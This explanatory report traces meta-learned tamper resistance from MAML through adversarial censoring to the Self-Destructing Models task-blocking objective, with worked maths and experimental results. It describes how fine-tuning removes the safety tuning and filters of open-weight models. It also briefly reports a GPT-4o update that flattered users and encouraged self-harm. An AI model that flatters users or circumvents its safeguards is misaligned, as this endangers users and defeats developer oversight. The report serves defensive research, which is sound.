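# From MAML to self-destructing models: the origins of meta-learned tamper resistance

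## Why would a developer want a model that is hard to fine-tune?

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Meta-learned tamper resistance is an attempt to train this resistance into the weights. During training, the developer simulates tampering, measures how well it works, and adjusts the weights so that the same tampering works less well next time.

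*Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022), written at Stanford University, described an early method of this kind. The goal was a language model that would still do the job its developer intended but would be a poor starting point for fine-tuning on one particular task the developer considered harmful. The name refers to mechanisms that stop an adversary from using a captured tool, but the model deletes nothing and keeps running. Most researchers who work on language models try to make them easier to adapt. The reasons for wanting the reverse depend on how adaptation works.

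### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. To judge whether an email is urgent, for example, it takes in the text as numerical codes for words or pieces of words, then multiplies and adds through many layers to produce a probability. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random, which makes the output useless, and training searches for better values.

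That search needs a score for how wrong the model is, called the loss. For a model that chooses between categories, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong.

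Gradient descent is the standard way of bringing the loss down. For every weight, calculus gives a slope: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient, written ∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. Each training step moves the weights a short distance downhill:

θ_new = θ − α ∇L(θ)

The factor α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For example, a toy model with one weight w and the loss (w − 3)² has a loss of 9 and a slope of −6 at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. If training had started at w = 2.9, the loss would have been 0.01 before the first step. How much a short run of training can achieve therefore depends on the starting point, or initialization, and the methods in this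 report all rely on that dependence.

Pretraining is the long, expensive first round of training on a huge, general collection of text or images. A language model usually learns to predict the next word or a hidden one, and the correct word is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually for a new task. It still uses gradient descent but starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

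Suppose a veterinary practice wants software that flags urgent emails, and the receptionist labels a hundred old messages as urgent or not. A network that starts with random weights has to learn English from those messages alone. If none of them contains the phrase "off his food", the network has no way to connect it with "won't eat". A pretrained network has already processed both phrases in many similar contexts and represents them with similar numbers, so training it on examples of one phrase also helps it classify emails that contain the other.

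Engineers think of such a network in two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of it, turns an email into a list of numbers. The head is a small final layer that multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For the veterinary practice, the engineer replaces any existing head with a new one that has random weights, then uses gradient descent to train either the head alone or the whole network on the hundred emails. So few examples can be enough because the network learned most of what it needs during pretraining. Mitchell and colleagues treat this ability to learn a new task from few examples as a defining capability of foundation models, the field's name for large pretrained models of this sort.

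### The same saving for a harmful user

Fine-tuning works the same way whatever the labels mean. If the hundred messages are social-media posts, labeled by whether the writer opposes the government, the same network and the same small effort produce a tool for finding dissidents. Mitchell and colleagues give this example, along with a rogue actor who adapts an object-recognition model to turn commercial drones into weapons, and someone who adapts a drug-discovery model to design neurotoxins.

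A real, much milder case occurred in June 2022, the same summer the paper was presented. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, released a model he had made by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model, on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for hateful and extremist content. The fine-tuned model reproduced the board's style, and Kilcher had it post there without revealing what it was. He didn't have to pretrain a language model because the research group EleutherAI had already pretrained GPT-J and released it for free. Once a developer has paid to pretrain a model, everyone who fine-tunes it avoids that expense.

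The attacker in the Stanford work has a full copy of the weights. Mitchell and colleagues model the attacker as searching through a set of adaptation procedures for the one that gives the best result on the harmful task. The procedures may differ, for instance, in learning rate or number of training steps, and the size of the set roughly represents the attacker's budget. An attacker with little data wants the pretrained model because it allows higher accuracy than a hundred examples could give on their own, while an attacker with plenty of data wants it to save computing time.

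The developer is worse off in one way, because nobody can recall the weights after release, so the defence has to be in them by then. The developer also has to know the harmful task beforehand and have data that resembles the attacker's. Mitchell and colleagues liken this to red teaming, in which security testers play the adversary to find weaknesses early, and they leave each developer to decide which uses count as harmful.

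### What existing tools can do once the weights are out

In the longer conference version of *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) named restricted access and export controls as the main defences then in use against such dual uses. They also reviewed licences, filters and safety tuning. Each has a different weakness once the weights are public.

Export controls restrict access to the resources needed to build models, especially advanced chips. They affect pretraining, the expensive stage, but a published model has already been pretrained. Anyone who downloads it only needs enough computing power for fine-tuning, which takes far less than pretraining.

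Under controlled release, a developer either keeps the weights and sells access through an online service, or gives them to people it has vetted. The second option fails if even one recipient leaks the weights at any time. Meta offered the weights of its language model Llama to approved researchers and government organisations. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a download link appeared on 4chan on 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began receiving requests for access. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) notes that anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. Henderson and colleagues use the leak as their example, and it is a good one because Meta had not chosen an open release. Even a developer who plans to share a model with only a limited group has a reason to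 care what a stranger could do with the weights.

A licence can forbid using a model for surveillance or weapons work, and a company with lawyers and a reputation to lose will probably comply. A repressive government has little reason to comply, and someone who got the files from a leak never agreed to any terms. The developer also can't see what happens on a private computer.

Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. They work well on a company's own servers, where the user cannot reach them. When the model and its filters are on the user's machine, the user can delete the filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) describe disabling them as trivial for anyone with access to the model.

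Safety tuning comes closest to what the Stanford group wanted, because it changes the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, often using human ratings of its answers. But further fine-tuning can undo this. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they cite experiments in which even harmless fine-tuning brought harmful behaviour back.

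The problem has persisted since 2023. Casper, Henderson and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because this open-weight model has more than three million downloads a month and there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

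Keeping every capable model closed would avoid all this, but it has drawbacks that both groups of researchers take seriously. Open weights spread control over the technology more widely and let outsiders study models that only a company's own staff could otherwise examine. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to reduce the conflict between openness and safety by changing what a developer releases.

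### Task blocking

They called the proposal task blocking. It trains a model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task without impairing it on desired tasks. The goal is that "an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model".

Suppose that training on a hundred labelled posts gives a randomly initialized network 60 per cent accuracy at identifying dissidents, and gives an ordinary pretrained network 80 per cent. By releasing the pretrained network, the developer has given the attacker an extra 20 points of accuracy. An ideally blocked model would reach 60 per cent at most, even after the attacker had tried every procedure the budget allowed, and the veterinary practice would still get the full benefit of pretraining when it fine-tuned the model on its emails. Mitchell and colleagues defined two formal measures of this difference, one for data and one for computing.

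This is a modest security guarantee. An attacker with enough data and computing power can always train a new network, and blocking gives no protection if the harmful task is so simple that a new network can learn it from a handful of examples. The comparison with starting from scratch also assumes that the attacker has no other pretrained model to use. Still, a stronger guarantee seems hard to make once an attacker has the model file. Casper and colleagues adopt much the same standard. They reason that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical method can only make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

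This is hard to build. The block has to survive training by someone who can see and change every weight. It also has to leave the desired task intact. Reading an email from a worried pet owner and reading a political post require largely the same language skills, so simply damaging the feature extractor would stop both uses.

Mitchell and colleagues meant the method to work alongside access restrictions. Export controls on chips are less effective when a harmful user can skip pretraining by starting from a released model. If that model gives the user no head start on the harmful task, the task again requires more data, computing power and skill, and controls on those resources regain some of their effect.

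Task blocking is meant to keep a model from doing a harmful task well even after an attacker fine-tunes it, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decline requests. A model that refuses to give instructions may still have the information in its weights, which is why further fine-tuning can bring it out. A developer can test a refusal by typing in a request, but testing a block requires carrying out the attack, tuning the learning rate and other settings as carefully as a determined adversary would.

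Many harmful uses also involve no request that a model could refuse. The builder of the dissident detector removes the model's old head, attaches a new one and trains on labelled posts. The feature extractor produces its output regardless of what he uses it for. Such an attacker cares about how useful the model's features are before and after fine-tuning, not how the original model behaved in conversation.

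### The paper and its authors

Mitchell, Henderson, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn first presented *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) at a workshop on pretraining at ICML 2022, a machine-learning conference. Mitchell and Henderson contributed equally, and the order of names was decided with a randomisation tool. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 27 November 2022. The peer-reviewed version, which lists Henderson first, appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in August 2023.

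The policy argument grew between the two versions. The workshop paper has only a short passage on access restrictions, while the 2023 version adds a full review of release tools, which covers the Llama leak. Henderson and colleagues are also more cautious about the evidence in the 2023 abstract, where they describe it as "a small-scale experiment".

Finn, the last author on both papers, was also the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task in a few steps of fine-tuning. The blocking algorithm builds on MAML.

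## How does MAML train a model to fine-tune well?

Pretraining usually produces weights that fine-tune well, but only as a side effect, because its loss doesn't measure how the network will perform after further training. MAML optimises that later performance directly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes this form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, as model-agnostic because it works with any model that gradient descent can train.

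### The inner and outer loops

MAML needs a collection of related tasks. For the email software described earlier, these might come from several hundred businesses, each with its own labelled messages and its own idea of what is urgent. The aim is to find an initialization θ that can be fine-tuned well for a new business using only a handful of its labelled messages.

Each round of training draws a small batch of tasks. For each task i, the inner loop simulates fine-tuning. It takes K labelled examples, computes the gradient of the task's loss L_i at θ, and takes a step with learning rate α:

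θ′_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

This is the ordinary gradient-descent step, and an inner loop can take several of them. It gives one set of adapted weights, θ′_i, for each task. The outer loop measures the loss of each set on fresh examples from the same task and adds up the results. MAML looks for the initialization that makes this sum as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σ_i L_i(θ′_i) = Σ_i L_i(θ − α ∇L_i(θ))

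The examples have to be fresh because a network can reach a low loss on K examples by memorising them. The program then discards the adapted weights and moves the initialization downhill, with a second learning rate β:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ′_i)

MAML computes the loss for this update using the adapted weights, but applies the update to θ, the weights from before the adaptation. After many thousands of rounds, the developer keeps only θ, which a user can fine-tune with standard gradient descent.

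### A gradient through a gradient

The slope in the outer update, ∇_θ L_i(θ′_i), is the meta-gradient. It measures how the loss after fine-tuning would change if fine-tuning had started from a slightly different place. Moving the start has two effects. It shifts the end point by the same amount, and it also changes the slope that the inner step follows, which shifts the end point again. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write out both effects with the chain rule:

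∇_θ L_i(θ′_i) = (I − α ∇²L_i(θ)) ∇L_i(θ′_i)

The last factor is the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights. The bracket converts it into a gradient at the starting weights. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a gradient unchanged. ∇²L_i(θ) is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves. With several inner steps, the formula has one such bracket per step, all multiplied together.

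A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Software avoids building this matrix by computing only its product with the gradient, which takes an additional backward pass through the network. The amount of computation still grows with the number of inner steps. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) therefore describes MAML as poorly suited to problems that need many fine-tuning steps.

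First-order MAML drops the Hessian, so the bracket becomes I and the outer loop uses ∇L_i(θ′_i) directly. It still differs from ordinary training on all the tasks, because it runs the inner loop and takes the gradient at the adapted weights. Finn and colleagues found that dropping the Hessian made the network computation about 33 per cent faster.

### Two tasks and one weight

A model with a single weight, θ, can show why the best starting point for fine-tuning may differ from the best model without fine-tuning. Suppose there are two tasks, each with the loss ½c(θ − a)², where a is the ideal weight for the task and c sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. The shallow task has a = 0 and c = 1, and the steep task has a = 1 and c = 9. Fine-tuning takes one step at a learning rate of 0.1.

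Joint training, which minimises the summed loss before any fine-tuning, gives θ = 0.9. This is close to the steep task's ideal weight because the same error produces nine times as much loss on that task.

The slope of each loss is c(θ − a), so one step multiplies the distance from the ideal weight by 1 − 0.1c. The step removes 90 per cent of the distance on the steep task but only 10 per cent on the shallow one. The summed loss after fine-tuning is therefore 0.405θ² + 0.045(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 0.1.

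| Starting weight | Summed loss before fine-tuning | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (joint training) | 0.45 | 0.3285 |
| 0.5 (first-order MAML) | 1.25 | 0.1125 |
| 0.1 (MAML) | 3.65 | 0.0405 |

From 0.1, one step on the steep task moves the weight to 0.91, so a bad start on that task matters little after fine-tuning. On the shallow task, a step from 0.9 only reaches 0.81. MAML starts near the shallow task's ideal weight because fine-tuning can't cover that distance by itself. As a result, the summed loss before fine-tuning is eight times as high as with joint training.

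First-order MAML settles at θ = 0.5, where the two gradients after the inner step, 0.9θ and 0.9(θ − 1), cancel. The full meta-gradient multiplies these gradients by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The second factor is small because moving the starting point has little effect on where the inner step ends on the steep task. First-order MAML omits both factors, so it gives the steep task too much influence. Fallah and colleagues prove that first-order MAML cannot, in general, come arbitrarily close to a point where the true meta-gradient is zero. The remaining error is negligible when the inner learning rate is small or the tasks are alike, but the two tasks here were chosen to be very different.

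Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, analysed the general version of this example for linear regression. They call a task hard if gradient descent solves it slowly, and show that MAML starts closer to the solutions of the hard tasks. Its advantage over joint training is largest when those solutions are close together and far from the solutions of the easy tasks. If every task is equally hard, the inner loop adds computation but brings little benefit.

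### The experiments of 2017

Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height (amplitude 0.1 to 5) and horizontal shift (phase 0 to π), and the network had to predict the wave's value at any input between −5 and 5. The small network had two hidden layers of 40 units, and the inner loop took one gradient step on ten points. For comparison, they pretrained an identical network on all the waves together and tuned the learning rate used to fine-tune it.

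When fine-tuned on five points from a new wave, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step and 0.35 after ten. The pretrained network's error went from 2.41 to 2.19. Finn and colleagues also trained 500 networks on one wave each and averaged their weights, but the best version of this starting point still had an error of 2.71 after ten steps. The MAML network could predict half of a wave when all the points came from the other half, so it had learned the periodic shape the tasks shared.

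They then tested MAML on two standard benchmarks for classifying images from few examples. One of them, Omniglot, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The network trained on 1,200 characters and was tested on different ones. Given one drawing of each of five new characters, it classified further drawings with 98.7 per cent accuracy, and with five drawings of each it reached 99.9 per cent. With 20 characters to choose from, the figures were 95.8 and 98.9 per cent. The best earlier method in the comparison had scored 98.4 and 99.6 per cent with five characters, only 0.3 percentage points lower in each case, and the research groups may not have split the characters between training and testing in the same way.

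MiniImagenet, which consists of photographs, is harder. The network again chose among five new classes, so guessing would score 20 per cent.

| Method | One photograph per class | Five photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuning | 28.86% | 49.79% |
| Best earlier method compared | 43.56% | 60.60% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| Full MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

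The differences between full and first-order MAML are well within the margins of error, which surprised Finn and colleagues. They suggested that networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often close to zero. Nichol and colleagues gave another reason, showing that for small steps, full MAML combines joint training with a push towards weights where a step that helps on one batch of a task's examples also helps on another. With a single inner step, first-order MAML keeps half of that push, because the gradient at the adapted weights already reflects how the slope changed along the way.

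The last experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In one, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. With MAML's initial weights, its average total reward was −50.69. One gradient step, based on 20 trial runs in the new task, raised that to 293.19, and three steps raised it to 315.65. In some of the movement tasks, ordinary pretraining gave a worse start than random weights.

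These networks were small even for 2017. The image classifiers had four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and each trained on a single graphics card. Researchers have since applied the principle to language models. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that learns from a long text while processing it, starting from an initialization trained through gradients of gradients.

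### Weights can determine what fine-tuning will do

Finn and colleagues also tried a restricted version of MAML on the cheetah, in which fine-tuning could change only a few additional input numbers, not the rest of the network. This version scored −40.49 before fine-tuning, slightly better than MAML's −50.69. After one step its score fell to −44.08, so choosing by the scores before fine-tuning would have meant picking the version that could not learn.

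Sine waves show this more clearly. Nichol and colleagues used a version of the problem in which the waves' shifts covered a full cycle, so the waves averaged to zero at every input. Joint training can do no better there than predict zero everywhere. A MAML network also predicts roughly zero before fine-tuning, but after training on ten points it closely follows the new wave. Two networks can therefore give almost the same answers but respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, because of differences in their weights that the outer loop produced. The method in *Self-Destructing Models* also depends on this, but its outer loop favours failure on the harmful task.

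In theory, a model's initialization can determine almost everything about what a single gradient step does. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) proved that for any continuous function of the training examples and a new input, a deep enough ReLU network has starting weights from which one gradient step produces that function to any desired accuracy. The function cannot depend on the order of the training examples, and the loss must have a gradient from which the correct label can be recovered. Cross-entropy and squared error meet the condition on the gradient, but some other common losses do not.

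Their proof constructs such a network. Separate channels carry information about the training inputs, the training labels and the new input. One channel is zero before the gradient step, and while it is zero, the final layers compute a simple function that serves only to send the label information back through the network. The step makes the channel nonzero, which switches the final layers to a different function. Finn and Levine note that this makes it possible to "impose any desired post-update function", even if the gradient points in the wrong direction.

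That result is encouraging for anyone who wants fine-tuning to fail, but it proves only that suitable weights exist. It does not show that an outer loop would find them, or that a network of practical size could have such weights and keep its other abilities. The proof also assumes a fixed learning rate and a single step, whereas an attacker can choose any rate and take more steps.

Finn and Levine tested whether MAML's initialization still helps during longer fine-tuning. They took an Omniglot network that had trained with five inner steps and fine-tuned it for 100 steps on 20 images, one for each of 20 characters. Its accuracy on new images didn't fall, while a network that started from random weights memorised the 20 images and did badly on others. The initialization therefore still helped after 20 times as many steps as meta-training had simulated. But those additional steps served the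 same goal as the meta-training, whereas every additional step of fine-tuning a blocked model works against the goal of its meta-training.

### Fast learning or good features?

MAML's results have two possible explanations. The outer loop may find weights from which fine-tuning can quickly reorganise the whole network, or it may build a good feature extractor, so that only the head needs to change much. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu et al., 2019) tested these explanations by training networks with standard MAML and then freezing layers during fine-tuning on new tasks.

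Freezing all four convolutional layers, so that only the head could change, lowered accuracy slightly. On MiniImagenet, it fell from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent with one photograph per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent with five. The researchers also let every layer adapt and measured how similar each layer's outputs were before and after, with 1 meaning identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The head has to change in any case, because the same output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

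A simplified method, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), also left the feature extractor out of the inner loop during meta-training. It scored 46.7 and 61.5 per cent on MiniImagenet, close to full MAML. Discarding the trained head and classifying each new photograph by how closely its features matched those of the labelled ones gave 48.0 and 62.2 per cent.

So on these benchmarks, most of what MAML stored in the initialization was good features. The training method still affected their quality. When Raghu and colleagues trained the same kind of network as an ordinary classifier on all the training classes and matched features in the same way, it scored only 39.7 and 54.4 per cent. The weights before fine-tuning did affect the result after it, but in a simpler way than the switch in Finn and Levine's proof.

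The image experiments are good evidence that meta-training can control how well a new head will learn from existing features. They are much weaker evidence that it can control what happens when fine-tuning substantially changes the feature extractor, because fine-tuning barely changed it in these tests. This matters for tamper resistance because an attacker can retrain every layer.

MAML can also work without reusing good features. The one-weight model above has no features to reuse, and MAML still found a better start than joint training. Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly studied Omniglot and MiniImagenet, and *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) argues that their conclusion depends heavily on those datasets. *BOIL* (2020) introduced a version of MAML that reverses ANIL by freezing the head in the inner loop, which forces the feature extractor to change.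 According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different dataset than the training tasks. An outer loop can evidently prepare a feature extractor to change in useful ways when the inner loop requires it to change.

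## Why reverse MAML instead of removing the information?

A developer could also try to block a harmful task by removing the information it needs. For example, if the feature extractor produced the same numbers for posts supporting and opposing the government, no head could use them to detect dissidents. Researchers had been training networks to remove information in this way for years before task blocking, mostly to make automated decisions fairer or to protect privacy.

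### Adversarial censoring

Deleting a sensitive attribute from the data isn't enough to hide it. A bank can remove gender from its loan applications, but a network may still infer it from occupation and spending. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Edwards and Storkey trained the feature extractor itself to conceal the attribute.

Their network has two heads on the same features. One predicts the label for the desired task, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other, called the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute. The adversary trains to predict gender as well as it can. The extractor trains to support the desired task and to make the adversary fail:

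minimise over extractor and desired head, maximise over adversary: L_desired − λ L_adversary

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising the whole expression over the adversary minimises that loss. The factor λ sets the weight of concealment relative to the desired task. Edwards and Storkey could also add a term that rewards features from which another network can rebuild the input. Concealment can't be the only objective, because an extractor that gives the same output for every input hides gender perfectly but is useless for anything else.

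Ideally, the adversary would retrain fully after every change to the extractor, but that would take far too long, so the program alternates between one small step for the adversary and one for the rest of the network. Edwards and Storkey did not prove that this converges, and they found it sensitive to the balance between the two sides. The extractor gets weak gradients if the adversary is very good and uninformative ones if it is very poor. The method beat an earlier fairness technique in most comparisons on census data, where the sensitive attribute was gender, and on hospital records, where it was race.

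*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced a trick that makes such training easy to program. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted classifiers trained on labelled synthetic images to work on real photographs too, so they trained an extractor whose features couldn't be used to tell whether an image was synthetic or real. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the adversary. This layer passes the features on unchanged when the network makes a prediction, but multiplies the gradient by −λ as it travels back through the network.

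Suppose the adversary's loss has a slope of −2 for some weight in the extractor. Ordinary gradient descent would raise that weight, which would help the adversary. With λ at 0.5, the slope arrives at the extractor as +1, and gradient descent lowers the weight instead. The adversary sits on the other side of the layer and trains on the ordinary gradient. The updates for the extractor's weights θ and the adversary's weights φ, with learning rate μ, are

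θ ← θ − μ (∇_θ L_desired − λ ∇_θ L_adversary)

φ ← φ − μ ∇_φ L_adversary

A single run of standard training software can therefore carry out both sides of the contest.

### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

In *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) applied gradient reversal to online reviews. Their network predicted a review's star rating while hiding the writer's age, sex or location. Without censoring, a discriminator identified which of five countries the writer came from with 53.4 per cent accuracy. Censoring location reduced this to 22.1 per cent, barely better than guessing, without making the rating predictions worse.

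Those figures came from the discriminators used in training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a newly trained classifier would do better. They trained a network on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and used an adversary to censor the writer's race, gender or age. (They used dialect as a stand-in for race.) They then froze the extractor and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its features. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary. The labels were evenly split, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

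| Desired task | Censored attribute | Attacker's accuracy without censoring | Attacker's accuracy after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In every row, the training adversary's accuracy ended at around 50 per cent. In the first row, it was 49.0 per cent when the new attacker reached 56.0. An attacker reached 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the censoring. Censoring removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age.

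The adversary's score measures only how well one classifier can predict the attribute while the extractor changes after each of the classifier's training steps. An attacker can train on fixed features for as long as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the extractor had only memorised how to hide the attribute in its training tweets. They ruled this out because the attribute leaked from those tweets too. Part of the leak probably came from rare words that one group used more, because these words appear too seldom in training for the network to learn to hide them.

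Stronger adversaries gave mixed results. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000 helped with gender and age but not race. Setting λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's score on race from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn the desired task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" without a separately trained attacker to check it.

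Later work did better on that test. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) put a small network, the scrubber, between a BERT language model and its heads. They trained the scrubber mainly to make the adversary uncertain, whereas earlier methods had rewarded making the adversary wrong. They reported that separately trained classifiers did little better than chance at recovering the censored attribute on eight datasets, including professional biographies, where that attribute was gender. So the leak that Elazar and Goldberg found may be due more to the methods of 2018 than to a limit on censoring itself.

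Even perfect censoring would leave a larger problem for open-weight models. These checks all train a new head on fixed features, but someone who has the weights can also train the extractor, which changes the weights that censoring relied on. The political post still contains the words that give the writer away, and the extractor still has the language ability needed to process them. If the scrubber is separate, the attacker could also take the features before they reach it.

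*Self-Destructing Models* draws the same distinction. The older methods optimise the original model to lack information, whereas the Stanford method optimises it to perform poorly after someone has adapted it. The Stanford experiment used censoring as a baseline.

### Models that transfer badly and models that edit well

Some researchers had already trained networks to perform badly on purpose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to protect a company's investment in an image classifier by making it useless on images its owner hadn't authorised. They trained the classifier to do well on one kind of data, the source domain, and badly on another. In its simplest form, their loss is

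L_source − min(1, 0.1 × L_blocked)

The second term rewards the network for errors on the blocked data, but only until its loss on that data reaches 10. Wang and colleagues added this cap because the subtracted loss can otherwise grow until it dominates training.

They also saw that the network could satisfy the simple form by changing only its last layers and leaving the feature extractor nearly unchanged. Anyone with a few labelled examples from the blocked domain could then repair the classifier by fine-tuning. Their full method therefore multiplies the blocked loss by a measure of the distance between the extractor's features for the two domains, again up to a cap.

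A network trained normally on handwritten digits with varied backgrounds classified plain digits, the blocked data, with 97.0 per cent accuracy. Non-transferable learning reduced that to 11.7 per cent, close to guessing among ten digits, while accuracy on the digits with varied backgrounds fell only from 91.3 to 89.2 per cent. The block also worked as a watermark, with the network failing only on images that carried a faint pattern. Six watermark-removal methods, some based on fine-tuning, didn't restore accuracy on those images.

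This is encouraging, but task blocking involves a different attacker. Someone who strips a watermark is trying to erase a behaviour and may not know what triggers it, whereas the attacker in task blocking has labelled examples of exactly the task the developer tried to block. Non-transferable learning also never simulates fine-tuning during training. It relies on widely separated features being hard to repair, but doesn't measure whether they are. Wang and colleagues did suggest that future work might restrict a language model to certain tasks.

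Other researchers were already training through simulated changes to a model in order to correct its mistakes. A network that mislabels one photograph can learn the right label in a few gradient steps, but those steps may change its answers on thousands of other photographs. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk et al., 2020) used meta-learning to prepare a network for such corrections. Each training step simulates a correction of up to ten gradient steps. The outer loop minimises the sum of three losses: the ordinary loss before the correction, a penalty if the correction fails, and a penalty for any change in the network's predictions on other images.

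They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by making 1,000 separate edits to the network, each assigning a random, usually wrong, label to one image. With ordinary training, an edit by plain gradient descent changed the test error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. Editable training reduced this to 1.42 points, and every edit succeeded. Before any edit, the two networks had almost equal error rates, 6.30 and 6.34 per cent. Sinitsin and colleagues attributed this to spare capacity, since a network with far more weights than its task requires can also meet extra constraints on how it will change.

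That is probably the most useful of these earlier findings for task blocking. An outer loop greatly reduced the side effects of fine-tuning without noticeably changing the network's earlier behavior. But the edits took only three or four steps and, like MAML's fine-tuning, served the goal of the training.

Mitchell, from the Stanford group, was also the first author of *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). It criticises editable training for altering the original model, which may then no longer make exactly the same predictions. Many newer editing methods leave the model's initialization alone and instead, according to *EMSEdit* (2025), train a separate network that converts ordinary fine-tuning gradients into better weight updates. This is sensible for editing a model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to block a task. An attacker won't use a separate network built to make the attack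 fail, so any resistance has to be in the model's own weights.

### The reversed objective

The Stanford method combines the subtraction used in censoring with MAML's simulated fine-tuning. Let θ′ be the weights after the inner loop has fine-tuned the model on the harmful task. The basic objective is

minimise over θ: L_desired(θ) − L_harmful(θ′)

The inner loop still lowers the harmful loss by gradient descent, as it would in MAML, because it simulates an attacker who wants to succeed. The outer loop then adjusts the initialization so that the same fine-tuning ends with a higher harmful loss while the desired loss stays low. With no inner steps, θ′ equals θ, so no attack is simulated and the method reduces to adversarial censoring, apart from one correction that MLAC adds.

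The minus sign creates a problem that MAML doesn't have. MAML minimises a loss that cannot go below zero, so its possible improvement is limited. The reversed objective maximises cross-entropy on the harmful task, which has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of the correct harmful-task label from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, which improves the objective by 4.6. Raising the probability of the correct desired-task label from 0.5 to 0.9 improves it by less than 0.6. Without a cap or some other correction, the objective rewards making a failed attack fail by a wider margin, even at the desired task's expense.

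A very high loss is undesirable for the developer because the model can still be useful to an attacker. In a task with two equally common labels, a model that gives each label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. A model with a loss of 4.6 on every example gives the correct label a probability of only about 1%, so an attacker who notices this can swap the two labels and have an excellent classifier. *Self-Destructing Models* describes this failure, and the correction just mentioned is meant to prevent it.

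Without the desired-task loss, the outer loop could maximise the harmful-task loss by scrambling every layer, which would leave fine-tuning little to build on. *Self-Destructing Models* calls this "unlearning of the entire network". Edwards and Storkey had the same problem with constant features. But the desired-task loss protects only the abilities that its data exercises. If the data only covers classifying veterinary emails, the objective doesn't require the model to keep its ability to summarise them.

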